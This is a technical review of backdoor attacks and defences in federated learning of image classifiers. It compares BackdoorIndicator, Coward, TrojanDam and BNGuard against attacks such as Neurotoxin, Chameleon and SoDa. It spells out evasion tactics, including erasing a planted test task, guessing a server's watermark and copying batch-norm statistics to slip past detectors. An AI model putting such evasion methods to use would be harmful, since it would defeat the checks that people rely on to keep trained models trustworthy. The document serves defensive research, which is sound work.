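Coward also did well against stealthier training. When a Neurotoxin attacker on CIFAR-10 used a noise blend and half the usual learning rate, BackdoorIndicator flagged 52.5% of the attacker's updates, and the backdoor succeeded 79.1% of the time. Coward flagged 99.5% of the updates and cut the backdoor's success rate to 4.1%.

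Against Chameleon, Coward flagged more malicious updates than BackdoorIndicator (94.5% versus 87.0%), yet the backdoor's final success rate was higher under Coward (26.1% versus 8.4%). Coward was also weaker when 70% of clients were malicious and pursued different targets, flagging 86.2% of malicious updates with attack success at 24.7%.

### Why a later backdoor can preserve or suppress an earlier one

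Li and Dai found that a second backdoor preserves the first, while Li and colleagues found that it suppresses the first. The results are compatible because Li and Dai's two backdoors shared a target label, and those of Li and colleagues did not. Li and colleagues suggest that a model represents different kinds of unfamiliar input in a similar way, so a new backdoor makes the model assign its target label to many of them.

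Suppose a server plants 100 letters labelled "bird" and 100 labelled "ship", and an attacker then trains in a backdoor that targets "bird". If the resulting model classifies 96% of each group as birds and 2% as ships, BackdoorIndicator would flag it for its 96% accuracy on the letters labelled "bird", and Coward would flag it for its 2% accuracy on those labelled "ship".

Honest clients have to forget enough of BackdoorIndicator's planted task to score below 95% on it, and remember enough of Coward's to score above 5%. A model that scored 40% on each task would pass both tests, so the two requirements are compatible.

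This account also raises some doubt about whether BackdoorIndicator measures memory. When Li and colleagues planted nothing, the malicious client's model still gave most of the unfamiliar characters the attacker's target label. A server might therefore detect some backdoors by counting the labels each model gives to unfamiliar images, much as DeepSight does with random noise. It would still have to distinguish a backdoor's target label from the label an honest model gives most often.

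Coward can miss a backdoor if the watermark's label matches the attacker's target, because the backdoor should then preserve the watermark. Li and colleagues tried watermark labels 1 to 9, but the attacker always targeted class 0, so that experiment didn't test a match. A server that chose one of ten labels at random would have a one in ten chance of a match, which would last throughout training if the server kept that label. Planting two watermarks with different labels ought to help, because a single target can't match both. Li and colleagues mention changing the watermark during training, and monitoring both the preserving and suppressing effects, as future work.

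### Attackers who know about the planted task

An attacker can evade BackdoorIndicator by deliberately erasing the planted task from its local model. Li and Dai tested a malicious client that trained on clean data for ten steps at a fairly high learning rate before training on the backdoor. BackdoorIndicator flagged only 53.0% of its updates, and attack success averaged 39.1%. Erasing the task requires a large change to the weights, so Li and Dai added clipping, which raised detection to 75.3% and reduced attack success to 9.9%.

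Forgetting doesn't help an attacker against Coward, because the attacker has to keep the watermark. Li and colleagues tested an attacker that guessed the watermark's label and planted a similar watermark of its own. When the attacker changed its guess every five rounds, Coward still flagged 99.5% of malicious updates. When the attacker changed its guess every round, Coward flagged only 62.5%, but the backdoor succeeded just 22.9% of the time in the global model. The imitation watermark, whose label differed from the backdoor's, reduced the backdoor's success rate in the attacker's own model from 98.9% to 73.9%.

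A more careful attacker might not need to guess. It could first train an honest model from the global model it received, then train a malicious model to match the honest model's answers on a varied collection of unfamiliar images. If the match also held on the server's images, the malicious model would lose and retain about as much as an honest client's model, and could pass both tests. But the triggered images may also be unfamiliar, so the malicious model would have to learn to treat them differently from all the other unfamiliar images. None of the adaptive attacks in these papers works this way.

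Anyone who has read the papers knows that a server might plant a task, but the server keeps the task's images and labels secret. Li and Dai argue that this secrecy defeats attacks that need to compute the defence's score. The server also restores the model's main-task statistics before sending it to clients, so they should see fairly normal accuracy on their own data.

The planted test is harder to keep secret if the server uses a public dataset. An attacker who suspected CIFAR-100 could download it and look for images that the received model classifies with unusual confidence, although models are often confident on unfamiliar images anyway. Because Coward's watermark is itself a backdoor, an attacker could also try trigger inversion on the global model, which would probably find a visible patch more easily than WaNet's warping. Neither paper tests these searches, and the forgetting attack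 on BackdoorIndicator doesn't require such a search.

### Hardening the model with TrojanDam

Dai and Li, who created BackdoorIndicator, later stopped trying to identify malicious clients. In *TrojanDam* (2025), they and their colleagues instead used out-of-distribution images to make the global model harder to backdoor. They cite BackdoorIndicator's weakness early in training as one reason. When an attacker joined early, the backdoor reached a success rate of about 40% before detection became reliable.

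TrojanDam, by Dai and colleagues, is based on the idea that backdoors survive averaging because they use parts of the network that honest training barely changes. The Neurotoxin attack deliberately targets these parts. TrojanDam tries to use them for other tasks, so that honest clients' updates will also change them and offset the attacker's.

At the start of each round, the server prepares two sets of out-of-distribution images. The "flood" set has 800 images with added noise and random labels, and the server changes both every round so there is always something new to learn. The "shadow" set has 300 images labeled by the current global model, and it substitutes for the main-task data that the server lacks. The same confident predictions that cause BackdoorIndicator's false alarms are useful here, because an out-of-distribution image that the model classifies as a bird produces internal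 features similar to those of real birds.

The server then looks for convolution kernels that respond strongly to the flood images but matter little to the shadow images. A convolution kernel is a small grid of weights that the network slides across an image. The server trains only the selected kernels and their batch-normalisation weights, up to 15% of the model's parameters, on both sets of images together. After the clients reply, it clips their updates to the average length and combines them all.

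Dai and colleagues tested TrojanDam on CIFAR-10 with one malicious client among the ten in each round. The attacks began at round 430 and lasted 600 rounds, except PFedBA, a trigger-optimising attack, which lasted 100. The table shows attack success near the end, and all three columns include clipping.

| Attack | Clipping alone | BackdoorIndicator | TrojanDam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise blend, PGD | 78.73% | 43.32% | 9.79% |
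| Edge case, PGD | 70.39% | 10.57% | 10.38% |
| Edge case, Chameleon | 51.66% | 12.89% | 20.67% |
| Optimised trigger, PFedBA | 97.47% | 96.57% | 35.97% |

TrojanDam did much better than BackdoorIndicator against the noise blend and PFedBA, but not against edge cases. It seems to delay backdoors rather than prevent them. In a longer test with a noise blend, the backdoor first reached 35% success at round 588 with 200 images in the flood set and at round 2,104 with 800. PFedBA passed 35% within 100 rounds.

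The choice of images matters more for the flood set than for the detectors. A Chameleon attack with a noise blend reached about 23% success when the flood set came from CIFAR-100, at least 65% when it used EMNIST characters, and at least 56% when it used pure noise. With random noise, BackdoorIndicator raised more false alarms but still caught 90% of malicious updates.

An adaptive attacker that tried to find the same kernels with its own images and avoid them reached only 19.7% backdoor success. Dai and colleagues attribute this to more frequent conflict with honest updates in the rest of the network. An attacker that sent very large updates reached 52.5% when the server didn't clip updates and 18.9% when it did.

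TrojanDam rejects no clients, so it avoids the false positives of both planted tests. The average still includes updates from honest clients with unusual data, though clipping may reduce their influence.

### SoDa's out-of-distribution triggers

An attacker can also use out-of-distribution images as triggers. *On the Out-of-Distribution Backdoor Attack for Federated Learning* (Xu, Zhang and Hu, 2025) gives the example of a traffic-sign classifier that reacts to a tree or a house number by the roadside. Unlike edge cases, such inputs don't belong to the main task.

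Planting out-of-distribution tests makes clean validation even less useful. A handwritten digit has no correct label among CIFAR-10's classes, so a server couldn't count errors on digits even if its validation set included them. It would have to check whether the model gave them all the same label, and benign models sometimes do that too.

In the basic attack, each malicious client replaces 30% of its data with out-of-distribution images, such as MNIST digits, and gives them all the target label. Existing defences caught this fairly easily because the updates looked unusual. SoDa, the stealthier version, first trains a reference model $\theta_{\text{ref}}$ on the client's clean data. It then trains the malicious model $\theta$ by minimising

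$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) + \lambda_m \lVert \theta - \theta_{\text{ref}} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda_d\bigl(1 - \cos(\theta, \theta_{\text{ref}})\bigr)$$

where the first term is the loss on the mixed data. The other two keep the malicious model close to the reference in distance and direction.

With 20 clients, four of them malicious, the SoDa attack had a 99.03% success rate on CIFAR-10 under plain averaging. Main-task accuracy was 91.80%, compared with 91.93% without an attack. Xu and colleagues tried eight existing defences. The attack's success rate was at least 99% under seven of them and 67% under the eighth, which uses an approximate geometric median.

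Xu and colleagues' own defence, BNGuard, uses the running statistics that the planted tests have to swap. White digits on a black background differ from photographs in brightness and contrast, which changes the mean and variance in the first batch-normalisation layer. For each client, BNGuard computes the average and spread of that layer's running means, and does the same for its running variances. It then uses these four numbers to sort the clients into two clusters and keeps the larger cluster.

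On CIFAR-10 with uneven data, BNGuard flagged 98.8% of malicious updates and 1.1% of honest ones. When the main task was recognising German traffic signs and the triggers were photographs of house numbers, the backdoor succeeded 5.1% of the time under BNGuard, compared with 93.9% under Multi-Krum. When BNGuard used statistics from a layer in the middle of the network, it missed about half of the malicious updates across three tests.

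BNGuard works only if the model uses batch normalisation and most clients are honest. It always splits the updates into two clusters, so it would discard some honest updates even in a round without attackers. A small pixel patch would probably change the first layer's statistics too little for BNGuard to detect.

Xu and colleagues assume the attacker knows nothing about the defence. An attacker who did know about it could copy the running statistics from its clean reference model into the malicious one before sending it. This might barely weaken the backdoor, since the global model's statistics are averaged mostly from honest clients anyway.

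The SoDa paper did not test its attack against BackdoorIndicator or any other planted test. There is reason to expect planted tests to do well, because SoDa trains a model to give one label to a whole class of unfamiliar images, and both BackdoorIndicator and Coward look for this behaviour. Detection should be easier still if the server plants handwritten characters and the attacker uses handwritten digits, because the two sets overlap. The result is harder to predict when the two sets look very different, since SoDa also keeps the malicious model close to one trained honestly from the same starting point.

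### Costs to the main task

Planting a task can reduce accuracy on the main one, but BackdoorIndicator reduced it only slightly on average. Li and Dai compared main-task accuracy with and without the defence in 48 attacks on CIFAR-10. The difference ranged from a loss of 3.4 percentage points to a gain of 3.0, with an average loss of about 0.3. Keeping the planted model close to the original helps preserve main-task accuracy. When Li and Dai removed this constraint by setting $\lambda$ to zero, accuracy was 76.1%, compared with 84.8% at the default value and 86.8% at twice the default.

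In Li and colleagues' tests against a plain attack on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 90.4% to 90.8% with Coward and 91.2% to 91.5% with BackdoorIndicator. The gap mostly disappeared when they tested stealthier attacks.

TrojanDam lowers accuracy more. Across the 14 attacks in its main CIFAR-10 comparison, accuracy was 0.4 to 3.1 points lower than with clipping alone. A larger flood set gave more protection but lowered accuracy further. In the longer test described above, accuracy was 89.0% with 200 flood images and 86.7% with 800.

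The planted task can also remain in the finished model. BackdoorIndicator adds the clients' average update to the model it sent out, which already contains the planted task, so any part of the task that honest training doesn't erase carries over to the next round. Random labels on out-of-distribution images probably matter little to users. Coward's watermark is more of a concern because Li and colleagues expect it to generalise partly to main-task images, so someone who learned the trigger might be able to make the model classify ordinary photographs as ships. The server could stop planting some rounds before the end to let the watermark fade, but it would then have no planted test in those rounds.
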